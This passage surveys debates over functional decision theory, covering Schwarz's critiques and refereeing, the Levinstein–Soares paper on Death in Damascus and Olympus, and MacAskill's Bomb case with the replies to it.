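CDT treats her existence as settled, so she stays childless and has the better life. Under FDT, if she supposes that she stays childless, she must also suppose that her father may have done the same, which halves the value of that option. So she has the child, and her life is worth 80 instead of 100. Schwarz grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average in cases like Blackmail, but he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better here.

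One commenter replied that the father cannot have faced the same choice. The daughter has the child because her own existence seems to depend on it. Her father could have reasoned the same way only if his existence depended on the same choice by his own father, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that she only needs reason to *believe* that her father faced the same choice. CDT and EDT handle such a case without paradox, and he asked to see FDT properly applied to it.

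Another objection is that the comparison is unfair, because the follower of CDT enjoys her childless life only because her father followed FDT. A longer reply on LessWrong suggested giving each agent a father who followed the same theory as she does. Followers of FDT then have children and are miserable, while followers of CDT are mostly never born. This comparison is more even, but it favors FDT only in an odd sense, since a follower of CDT who exists to make the choice still has the better life. As in Blackmail, the argument depends on whether to count the people who never get to choose.

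Yudkowsky and Soares could better defend FDT by appealing to their formula. The daughter's beliefs surely differ from her father's, so the formula does not make his choice change with hers. But by the same reasoning, the ten voters in their election example could not count on one another. Without an account of how alike two people's reasoning has to be, it is therefore impossible to tell whether Procreation is a counterexample to FDT.

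### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz agrees that people who refuse to give in to threats, or who cooperate with their copies, have an apparent advantage. Situations roughly like these have probably come up often in human evolution, so one might expect natural selection to have produced people who choose as FDT recommends. He thinks selection could have produced the same result by changing what people care about, while leaving them to follow CDT.

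In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But suppose that Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, so that what matters to her is the total:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
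|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is now never worse for her and sometimes much better, so CDT recommends it. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than pay her, CDT recommends refusing, and blackmailers have the same reason to avoid him as to avoid a follower of FDT. To design an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would have it follow CDT and care what happens to others. He points to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller versions of the idea.

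The longer LessWrong reply complained that this replaces the problem with an easier one, as if a chess program won by redefining checkmate. Schwarz answered that changing the problem was the whole point, since he was discussing how to build an agent that does well. His suggestion does weaken the argument that a designer needs FDT to get a machine that cooperates and resists threats. It leaves open what a selfish Twinky should do, and there Schwarz simply holds that she should confess. (He had called FDT's advice in this case "insane" too, but later withdrew the word, while still thinking the advice wrong.)

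Pride can also harm Donald. If a blackmailer misjudges him, Donald ruins himself over a small sum, just as a follower of FDT would. Unlike the FDT follower, however, he gets what he wanted by his own standards.

Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise. In 2022 a reader's example about autopilots led him to one that might arise. Three pilots steer a plane by majority vote, using the same data. Cosmic rays might have affected one of them, in which case it would be better to divert. A pilot's vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree, and then something has probably gone wrong. So CDT seems to recommend that each pilot vote to divert, even when the risk is tiny and they would do better to carry on. EDT recommends voting to carry on. Schwarz called this "at first glance,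 perplexing" and said such a case seems relatively easy to set up.

### The referee's complaints

Schwarz thinks a publishable philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly placed in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT met only the first standard. Some of the wording he quotes differs from the public version, so he probably refereed another draft, but most of his complaints also apply to the public text.

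Schwarz first objected that the paper conflates the question of what would happen if the agent took only one box with the question of what would happen if FDT's output were "take one box". Suppose the agent can see that the box is empty. The natural answer to the first question is that she would get an empty box, but the answer to the second is supposed to be that she would probably get a million dollars. If Yudkowsky and Soares meant the first question, Schwarz argued, they would be offering a version of CDT with an unusual view of what "would" means in English, and they would need to argue for that view.

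The public version still has this ambiguity. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce expected utility in terms of what would happen if the agent performed an action, but a few pages later they give a rule that sets the output of the agent's decision function. The two can differ. When Fiona considers refusing to pay a blackmailer with perfect foresight, she imagines a world in which no threat arrives, so she judges refusing by a situation in which she never refuses anyone. Schwarz recommended dropping the claims about what would happen if she acted and discussing only FDT's output. That would make the theory clearer without changing its advice, so this is mainly a complaint about presentation.

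Schwarz's complaint about James Joyce's representation theorem is more serious. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain basic conditions must be maximising expected utility, so it gives a decision theory more general support than verdicts on particular cases do. Yudkowsky and Soares state that Joyce's theorem for CDT also applies to FDT. They reason that Joyce left open how an agent should work out what would happen under each option, and that FDT differs from CDT only in how it answers that question.

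Schwarz replied that FDT violates the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem. The first is that an agent who supposes that an option is true must end up with coherent probabilities, and the second is that she must then be certain of that option. But supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have arguably makes her probabilities incoherent. And in the blackmail case, supposing that FDT's output is "refuse" makes it likely that she never refuses anyone, because no threat arrives. Perhaps Yudkowsky and Soares could meet the second condition by treating policies as the options, since a policy of refusing any threats can hold even if none arrives, but that would not help with the first. Schwarz objected to the paper's claim to have a representation theorem, though he did not think FDT needed one to be publishable.

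Schwarz also found the paper's criticisms of the rival theories "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". The draft criticised EDT over medical cases like the Smoking Lesion, although Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. In the public version, Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this and rely more on XOR Blackmail. The draft also claimed that EDT recommends any act its follower is certain she will perform. Schwarz could not see why. He guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares took the value of an act with zero probability to be undefined, and then treated any number as greater than an undefined value.

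Yudkowsky and Soares kept the claim, but the public version adds a second argument that doesn't need certainty. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, which would leave her $900 worse off, so EDT tells her to take the $1. This is a more serious problem for EDT, but it arises only if she already expects to take the $1. If she expects to take the $100, EDT tells her to take the $100.

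Schwarz found the criticism of CDT weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal decision theorists ask people to imagine the agent's act changing while the behaviour of her decision function stays the same, which they compare to imagining a working calculator that gets a sum wrong. Schwarz asked who had ever said that. A causal decision theorist who imagines the agent taking one box can also imagine her decision function choosing one box, and hold only the earlier prediction fixed. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a wrong prediction is unlikely but possible. Schwarz added that the paper ignored nearly all the detailed versions of CDT and discussed only Pearl's, which he considers comparatively sketchy.

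Schwarz also complained that the paper lacked a good account of impossible suppositions and didn't discuss similar theories by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. The public version cites a 1994 article by Gauthier in a list of related work but doesn't mention Fisher. Another revision could have fixed these gaps and the thin treatment of CDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares would have had to find a new argument for the claim about Joyce's theorem or remove it.

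Schwarz thought that a journal could probably have published the paper after a few more rounds of major revisions. He noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He blamed the rejection mainly on a presentation that was much less clear and accurate than it could have been, and denied that the paper failed because its authors were outsiders or because it broke some obscure academic convention. Schwarz was a referee and the editors made the decision, but his explanation fits his complaints, most of which do not depend on favouring CDT.

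In 2022 Schwarz suggested that philosophers had also received FDT poorly because people usually defend it with "hubris", though he described this as anecdotal. He was replying to a commenter who had found his supposed technical errors "very concerning".

### Newcomb's Revenge

The same year, Schwarz returned to the subject in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. Even CDT tells an agent to commit to one-boxing if she can do so before the forecast. By "committing", Schwarz means turning her future self into something like an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything further. He has some sympathy for the view that an ideally rational agent could do this. Such an agent could end up taking one box without *deciding* to take it.

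One might go further and say that everyone should adopt a one-boxing disposition now, in case they ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz thinks this line of thought leads naturally to theories like FDT. He objects that the disposition could also be costly, and describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but this time the demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she worked out that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since nothing rewards leaving one behind. If the predictions are correct, the winnings are:

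| Disposition in the original problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Someone who faces each problem once ends up $1,000 richer if she is a two-boxer. Schwarz sees no reason to think that people are more likely to meet one demon than the other, or that one is less fair. Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a mind reader who rewards people for being two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. They set such cases aside because the reward depends on what the agent would do in a problem other than the one she is facing. The difference is real, but someone choosing a disposition for life has to care about every situation in which that disposition will affect what she gets.

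How often each kind of situation occurs therefore matters a good deal. In 2023 a commenter argued that people face something like Newcomb's problem all the time, because others decide whether to trust them by judging their character, and hardly anyone rewards untrustworthiness. This seems right about ordinary life. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and other people, and wondered how much of the case for FDT depends on assuming that they want only money or fewer years in prison. Someone who dislikes betraying a friend has a reason to keep her word even if she follows CDT.

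## The published paper: Levinstein and Soares in the Journal of Philosophy

Soares also wrote a paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with the academic philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, and this one did get into a journal. They presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version, and the journal published it in May 2020. An anonymised manuscript from August 2019 shows how the argument stood three months before MIRI's announcement.

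Soares and Levinstein looked for problems in which they expected nearly everyone to agree that following CDT or EDT leads to a bad decision. They did not base their argument on Newcomb's problem, because philosophers had been arguing about it for half a century.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the problem that gives the paper its title. In the paper's version, Death visits an agent in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. Otherwise she survives, which is worth $1,000 to her. Yesterday Death predicted which city she would choose and chose the same one. His predictions are never wrong, and he cannot change his choice now.

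CDT treats Death's location as something her choice cannot affect. But she doesn't know where he is, and her best clue is what she herself is about to do. If *p* is her probability that she will stay, it is also her probability that Death is in Damascus. So CDT gives:

- Staying: (1 − *p*) × $1,000
- Fleeing: *p* × $1,000 − $1

| Her probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | CDT's advice |
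|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $999 | Flee |
| 90% | $100 | $899 | Flee |
| 50.05% | $499.50 | $499.50 | Indifferent |
| 10% | $900 | $99 | Stay |
| 0% | $1,000 | −$1 | Stay |

The surer she is of choosing one option, whether staying or fleeing, the better the other looks. Once she settles on one, CDT therefore recommends the other.

James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have tried to rescue CDT from this, using a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms developed. Suppose the agent begins 90% sure that she will stay. She calculates that fleeing is worth much more. Since she knows that she follows CDT, she becomes more confident that she will flee, and therefore more confident that Death is in Aleppo. She recalculates with the new probabilities until they stop changing, when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay. Joyce holds that she may then do either. Arntzenius thinks CDT only tells her what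 to believe at that point. Soares and Levinstein reject this view because they want a decision theory to guide action.

They object to Joyce's answer because it lets her pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, where she is certain to die. The same equations allow for larger losses. If fleeing cost $500, she would settle on a 75% probability of staying and a 25% probability of fleeing. When MIRI announced the paper, it claimed that a follower of CDT would give up "arbitrary amounts of utility" in this way. That is too strong, because she values her life at $1,000 and would never pay more than that.

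FDT has no such instability. When Fiona supposes that her decision function outputs "flee", she also supposes that Death predicted this and went to Aleppo, so she dies and is $1 poorer. If it outputs "stay", she dies without paying. She therefore stays, as she would under EDT.

A causal decision theorist can reply that wherever the agent goes, she would have survived in the other city. Soares and Levinstein accept that this is true in CDT's sense of "would", but find it "cold comfort" to someone who knew all along that she was going to die. Their complaint is fair, but one-boxers have long made the same complaint against two-boxers.

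### The random coin and the mountain

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, made the problem harder for CDT in 2014. In his version, fleeing is free, but the agent can pay $1 for a coin whose outcome not even Death can predict, and use it to choose her city. She is certain to die without the coin and has a 50% chance of surviving with it, so buying it is worth $499.

CDT assigns the coin the same value but recommends against buying it. If she thinks one city is more likely to be safe than the other, she gives it a better than even chance, so going there is worth more than $500. If she thinks they are equally likely to be safe, each is worth $500, and the coin costs a dollar without causing anything good. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed causal decision theorists would follow this advice, though they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin.

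Their own case, Death on Olympus, is meant to leave no such escape. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is again worth $1,000. If she dies on the mountain, she talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, so dying there is worth $500 after the cost of the climb.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
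|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, which makes it a *causally dominated* option. Joyce's method cannot help, because no probabilities make climbing the best option. Even an agent who is sure she is about to climb, and so sure that Death is on Olympus, will calculate that she should go to Aleppo and live. A follower of CDT therefore ends up in one of the cities, where Death meets her and she gets nothing. Fiona reasons that Death will be wherever her function sends her, so she compares $0 in either city with $500 on Olympus, and climbs.

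Soares and Levinstein conclude that every standard version of CDT is wrong. But taking one box in Newcomb's problem is causally dominated too. Anyone who takes both boxes already accepts that she should avoid a dominated option even when the people who choose it end up richer, and she can reject the mountain for the same reason. The new case is therefore most likely to persuade readers who were undecided about Newcomb's problem, or whose confidence in two-boxing came from the details of that problem.

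### XOR Blackmail

EDT handles all these cases the same way FDT does, so Soares and Levinstein needed a separate argument against EDT. They chose XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein had published in 2015. In it, an honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if she has no termites and will pay $1,000, or has termites and will not pay.

The 2019 manuscript adds a calculation that the workshop paper lacked. If *t* is the probability of termites, Soares and Levinstein work out FDT's values as follows:

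- Paying: −$1,001,000 × *t* − $1,000 × (1 − *t*)
- Refusing: −$1,000,000 × *t*

The first line seems to contain a slip. If the agent's function outputs "pay", the predictor sends no letter when the house has termites, so in that case she loses $1,000,000, not $1,001,000. The correction doesn't change the verdict. If the chance of termites is 10%, an agent who pays loses $100,900 on average and one who refuses loses $100,000.

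A defender of EDT might point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000, while those who refuse all have termites and lose $1,000,000. "Why ain'cha rich?" therefore favours paying. Soares and Levinstein answer that paying changes only the circumstances in which the letter comes, not how many houses are infested. For Fiona, this answer depends on counting the homeowners who never get a letter, much as her refusal to pay an ordinary blackmailer depends on counting the people whom nobody threatens, while a causal decision theorist can refuse without counting them.

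Defenders of EDT can also choose a policy before any letter arrives, and will then refuse to pay. Researchers at MIRI discussed this option with the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead in Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). Scott Garrabrant of MIRI gave XOR Blackmail as an example that separates EDT from CDT when agents update on what they observe, but thought the two were much harder to separate when agents don't update. He partly held that an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner who identifies with her algorithm. This view is much more favorable to EDT than that of Levinstein and Soares, who call it "fatally flawed".

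### The despot and the button

Joyce's Murder Lesion seems to be a problem for FDT. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 because he will take revenge on the country, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Among people with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss. Among people without it, 10% shoot and all of them hit.

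Given these figures, two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −17 and recommends not shooting. Under CDT, shooting is worthwhile if the agent thinks she has less than a 25% chance of having the lesion. But becoming inclined to shoot raises her estimate of that chance, so her deliberation settles where the estimate is exactly 25%, and she sometimes shoots. Soares and Levinstein think it irrational that followers of CDT predictably do worse in such cases than people who never shoot.

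To apply FDT, Levinstein and Soares first have to specify how the lesion affects people. It cannot change what the FDT function outputs for a given input, because that output is a mathematical fact. They therefore suppose that with probability *y* a hard-wired routine decides for the agent, and that otherwise she does what FDT recommends. The recommendation only matters when she follows it, and in those cases the chance of a lesion is still 20%. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, or 2 × (1 − *y*) overall, so FDT recommends shooting.

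Soares and Levinstein concede that people who shoot may end up worse off on average than people who don't, though they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. This defence is reasonable, but it closely resembles the one causal decision theorists give when one-boxers ask them why they aren't rich, and Soares and Levinstein had just criticised CDT for poor average results.

FDT's recommendation in Andy Egan's Psychopath Button also depends heavily on how someone draws the diagram. Pressing the button would kill all psychopaths, which Fiona, the FDT agent, would like, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. Soares and Levinstein assume that being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various situations. Whether Fiona is one then depends on what her function outputs, so she doesn't press. If psychopathy were instead a condition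 that partly controlled people's actions by bypassing their reasoning, they would treat it like the lesion. FDT's formula doesn't determine which model of psychopathy is right.

### From the workshop to the journal

Much of the wording stayed the same between 2017 and 2019. The most important change concerns how predictors work. In the workshop paper, Soares and Levinstein said that Death runs a copy or near-copy of the agent's decision procedure, and that good predictors generally use procedures like the ones they predict. The later manuscript allows Death to look the agent up in an appointment book. Soares and Levinstein argue that if the book is reliable, its entry for the agent depends on what her algorithm outputs, however the entry got there.

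Levinstein and Soares also added a case in which FDT recommends two-boxing. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor bases her forecast only on eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both boxes, because her eyes would be blue whatever her function output. So FDT's advice depends on both how the predictor makes her forecasts and how accurate they are. They grant that they need a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm.

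They also changed their treatment of CDT. The workshop paper assumed that the agent in Damascus would choose by tossing a mental coin weighted to match her beliefs, partly on the view that a rational person's expectations about her own behaviour should be accurate. In 2019 they made tossing a mental coin one of her options and argued that she would want it weighted to match her beliefs, since any other weighting would make one city look better than the other.

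The workshop paper ended with the claim that FDT can succeed generally only if someone develops a theory of logical impossibility. In the published version, Levinstein and Soares allow that someone might instead reformulate FDT to avoid the problem, and concede that without one or the other FDT "will remain underspecified in important respects".

In the published 2020 abstract, Soares and Levinstein no longer call the counterexamples to EDT and CDT "fatal". They also dropped the earlier abstract's admission that a full version of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Levinstein's name now comes first, but that is also alphabetical order. The 2019 manuscript omits Dai's and Yudkowsky's names because Soares and Levinstein had to remove anything that might identify themselves, so the omission doesn't show that they were distancing the paper from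 its origins.

MIRI had made a bolder claim about the paper in 2017, writing that FDT "outperforms all earlier theories in utility gained" in every case the paper considers. But EDT does exactly as well as FDT in the Damascus and Olympus cases, and Soares and Levinstein did not claim that FDT does better than every earlier theory in the despot case.

### Older theories with similar advice

Levinstein and Soares mention in a single sentence that Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier had proposed related ideas. They could have added Edward McClennen and Justin Fisher. Each of the five can support some of FDT's unusual advice without asking what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output.

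Gauthier's *constrained maximiser*, from his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma when she expects the other player to be disposed to cooperate. If people can tell who has this disposition, constrained maximisers get the benefits of cooperation and people who always maximise their own gain do not. Gauthier infers that it is rational to have this disposition, and then that it is rational to act on it. FDT recommends actions directly, without first establishing which disposition it is rational to have.

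By 1994 Gauthier had also restricted his view, holding that an agent should carry out a plan only if she still expects to end up better off than if she had never adopted it. This test supports paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, since the agent is alive because of her promise. But if a blackmailer threatens her despite her policy of refusing, sticking to the policy would leave her worse off than never having had it, so she may pay. Fiona, by contrast, would refuse if the blackmailer were reliable enough.

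McClennen's *resolute* chooser makes a plan and keeps to it, even when she would have preferred to do something else had she made no plan. She too pays the driver. She does so because of a resolution she actually made, but people who face Newcomb's problem have usually made none before the predictor arrives. Fisher's disposition-based theory doesn't require a resolution. Fisher judges an act by whether it comes from the disposition that would have been best to have. A disposition is an ordinary trait that exists before the forecast and can cause it, so Fisher can explain the benefit of being a one-boxer in causal terms.

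Meacham's 2010 *cohesive* theory is closest to Dai's. Under this theory, an agent should follow the strategy that was best according to the beliefs she had before any evidence, so the theory can recommend paying in counterfactual mugging. It specifies which beliefs an agent should use to compare strategies, and it works with either causal or evidential reasoning. It does not include FDT's further claim that an agent should treat her copies' choices as changing with her own.

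Spohn argued in 2012 that CDT itself recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theorists usually model the effects of an agent's act but not its causes. Spohn also models the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead to the act. If the forecast depends on the same state of mind, an agent who is still forming that state has a causal reason to take one box. Levinstein and Soares name Spohn's theory as the one possible exception to their claim that every version of CDT recommends against climbing Olympus. Spohn's theory differs from FDT mainly in treating the link between choice and forecast as causal.

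### Why the journal may have accepted it

Journals keep referees' reports private, so any explanation of this paper's success must be inferred from its text and history. One obvious explanation is Levinstein's involvement. According to his *Curriculum Vitæ*, he received his doctorate from Rutgers in 2013, held research posts at Bristol, Oxford and Rutgers, and joined the University of Illinois in 2017, with decision theory among his specialities. His reputation should not have swayed the referees, since the manuscript was anonymous (although the 2017 version was online with both names on it). His knowledge of what referees expect probably helped more.

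The paper deals with the literature better than the one Schwarz refereed. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares discussed only Pearl's version of CDT. Levinstein and Soares also use Pearl's diagrams, but they first set out CDT in more general terms and spend several pages on Joyce's and Arntzenius's defences of it.

They also claim less. The manuscript doesn't mention Joyce's representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had said applied to FDT. It leaves out the transparent boxes, the hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging and ordinary blackmail, the cases in which an agent following FDT gives up something in plain view for the sake of situations she is not in. In a note, they say only that the version of FDT its authors prefer has "a few more important differences" that don't matter for the cases at hand. In 2017 the same note referred readers to Dai. Referees could therefore judge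 the idea of subjunctive dependence without accepting the advice that Schwarz found hardest to believe. This seems the most likely of the explanations, though nothing in the record confirms it.

The presentation may have helped too. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as structurally very similar to CDT, with a broader view of what depends on the agent's choice, and they don't argue from the needs of AI design. The introduction to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a follow-up in which Soares answers a reader's questions, likewise explains that FDT usually behaves like CDT. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later recalled, in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, that Yudkowsky and Soares had also chosen a causal-looking version of FDT for their paper because they thought it would be easier to explain to philosophers. Their paper failed, so this choice cannot have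 been enough by itself.

Both papers admitted that they lacked a theory of impossible suppositions, so that doesn't explain why one was accepted and the other rejected. Luck might explain much of the difference. Leading philosophy journals reject nearly everything, and two decisions, probably based on reports from different referees, are little evidence for any other explanation.

Publication also doesn't show that academic philosophers were coming round to FDT, and even Levinstein may not hold it. His University of Illinois staff profile, *Ben Levinstein*, describes him as a proponent of FDT "(on some days)". In a 2026 forum post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critic of the theory counted him as a supporter, then added a correction saying that he is not one. The critic doesn't explain how he found out, and neither source quotes Levinstein.

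## William MacAskill's critique and the Bomb case

By 2019 many contributors to LessWrong took FDT seriously, but academic decision theorists had said little about it in public apart from Schwarz's blog post. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, suggested to the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill that they might find a quick way to understand the disagreement. This led MacAskill to write *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), a note he posted on LessWrong, where FDT's defenders could reply. He apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper and short of references, but he preferred not to delay it further.

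MacAskill directed his critique mainly at Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and concluded that FDT has fatal problems in its current form. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI who had commented on a draft, posted his objections under the finished note.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known argument is a thought experiment called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but may contain a bomb that would burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to see which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. Otherwise, Left is empty. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, the predictor explains that the prediction was "Right", so there is a bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and knows that nobody will ever predict her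 actions again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's decision function outputs "Left", it also did so in the simulation, and there is almost certainly no bomb.

| | Judged after reading the note | Judged before the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | She burns to death | 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning, otherwise no cost |
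| Take Right | She loses $100 | She loses $100 |

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing *B* dollars. Judged beforehand, a policy of taking Left costs *B*/10²⁴ on average, which is better than paying $100 unless *B* is more than $10²⁶, about a trillion times the world's annual output. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a risk of painful death far greater than 1 in 10²⁴, even if they would refuse to put a price on burning to death.

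Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about which column of the table should guide an agent who has already read the note. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski argues for the second column. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that a policy should be judged by the odds before they get there. He likens an agent who objects to the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. A MIRI employee compared MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

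These comparisons leave out the most troubling feature of Bomb, which is that the agent can still take Right and live. The gambler has already lost her money, and the passenger is already in the air. Demski has to say that the agent is not making a fresh decision, because the predictor has already examined the same decision. That is FDT's central claim, so it will not reassure anyone who doubts the theory.

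MacAskill supports his verdict with a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If a decision-maker is certain what state the world is in and what each option would give her, she should choose the option with the highest utility. He thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. He answers the objection that nobody should ever be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle would work for someone who is nearly certain.

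As several commenters pointed out, Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, however obvious the principle sounds. It also forbids leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent. People who accept Yudkowsky and Soares's advice in those cases have therefore already rejected the principle, while those who reject the advice can conclude that FDT is wrong without appealing to Guaranteed Payoffs.

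The MIRI employee offered a gentler counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. A predictor bets two dollars to the agent's one on the toss of a fair coin. If she wins, the predictor pays only if it predicted that she would have paid after losing. Nothing else depends on the bet. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average. A follower of Guaranteed Payoffs keeps her dollar whenever she loses, so she never collects when she wins. This is counterfactual mugging with small stakes and a bet that the agent accepted. Much of the example's appeal may come from the feeling that people should honour their bets.

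Another commenter suspected that Bomb is persuasive partly because people reason badly about tiny probabilities. Many would refuse $100 to press a button that had the same minute chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. With an error rate of 1%, a policy of taking Left would cost $10 on average, compared with about $100 for taking Right. FDT's advice then looks much less monstrous, but MacAskill can still object that an agent who sees the fine in Left and takes Left anyway loses $900 more than she had to.

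### What the simulation saw

MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent also read a note and saw a bomb. This matters because FDT chooses an output for a particular observation. If the simulation saw an empty box, its choice shows only what the agent does on seeing an empty box. An agent who sees a bomb can then take Right, which both FDT and MacAskill recommend.

FDT recommends Left only if the simulation saw what the agent sees now. But then, as one commenter argued, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. A purely selfish agent might reason that if she is the simulation, nothing she chooses will matter to her, because the simulation ends when she chooses. If she is real, Left will kill her, so she takes Right.

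According to the commenter, UDT cannot recommend this because it evaluates whole histories of the world, and nothing in those histories marks which person is "me". A follower of UDT therefore has to care about her copies. The commenter thought this was acceptable in an AI system, which nobody has reason to make selfish in this way, but a problem for people, who may well be selfish. Someone replied that even a selfish person would commit to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but had no answer for a person who had not made that commitment.

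### Nationality, lesions and calculators

MacAskill also argues that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor can do better than chance without simulating anyone, for example by going by nationality if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. That method doesn't involve anything like running the agent's decision function, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He says that if FDT's defenders insist the prediction still depends on the agent's decision function, they need to explain what that means, and that until they do, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a theory.

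Most commenters favoured taking both boxes. If the predictor goes by nationality alone, an Englishwoman will find the opaque box empty whatever she does. Levinstein and Soares say much the same about a predictor who goes by eye colour. EDT also recommends two-boxing if the agent knows her nationality, because her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box. MacAskill would have a stronger case if the predictor went by something the agent could not observe, such as a gene. EDT may then recommend one-boxing, while FDT will not. But this case resembles the Smoking Lesion, where most people think FDT is right to ignore the correlation.

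Demski took the objection more seriously. He shares the intuition that FDT recommends two-boxing too often, and thinks a future account of dependence would have to handle such cases correctly. Suppose the agent is a Scot who tends to two-box partly because of a fairy tale that one in ten Scots reads as a child. If she imagines herself one-boxing, perhaps she should imagine the other readers one-boxing too, which would slightly change the statistics the predictor uses. So even a forecast based on nationality might depend slightly on her decision.

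MacAskill next argues that FDT's recommendations can change abruptly. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion, that makes people tend to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the theory recommends two-boxing. He then imagines the process becoming gradually more complicated until it amounts to a predictor who reasons about the agent. At some point FDT must start recommending one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference.

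Demski, a MIRI employee, replied that every theory that tells people to maximise something has sudden switches in what it recommends. He gave the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels, who will at some point switch to the more expensive one if it gradually lowers its price.

This reply works only if dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the probability that the forecast would change along with the agent's output. One-boxing then gains *d* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so FDT should switch to one-boxing when *d* reaches 0.1%. The two options are equally good at that point, as the hotels are when their prices match, and choosing the wrong one near it costs almost nothing. But if the process either does or does not implement the agent's function, one small physical change moves *d* from 0 to 1, and one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse to $999,000 better. An agent who was unsure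 whether the process implemented her function could still switch gradually, but MacAskill can stipulate that she knows all the physical facts.

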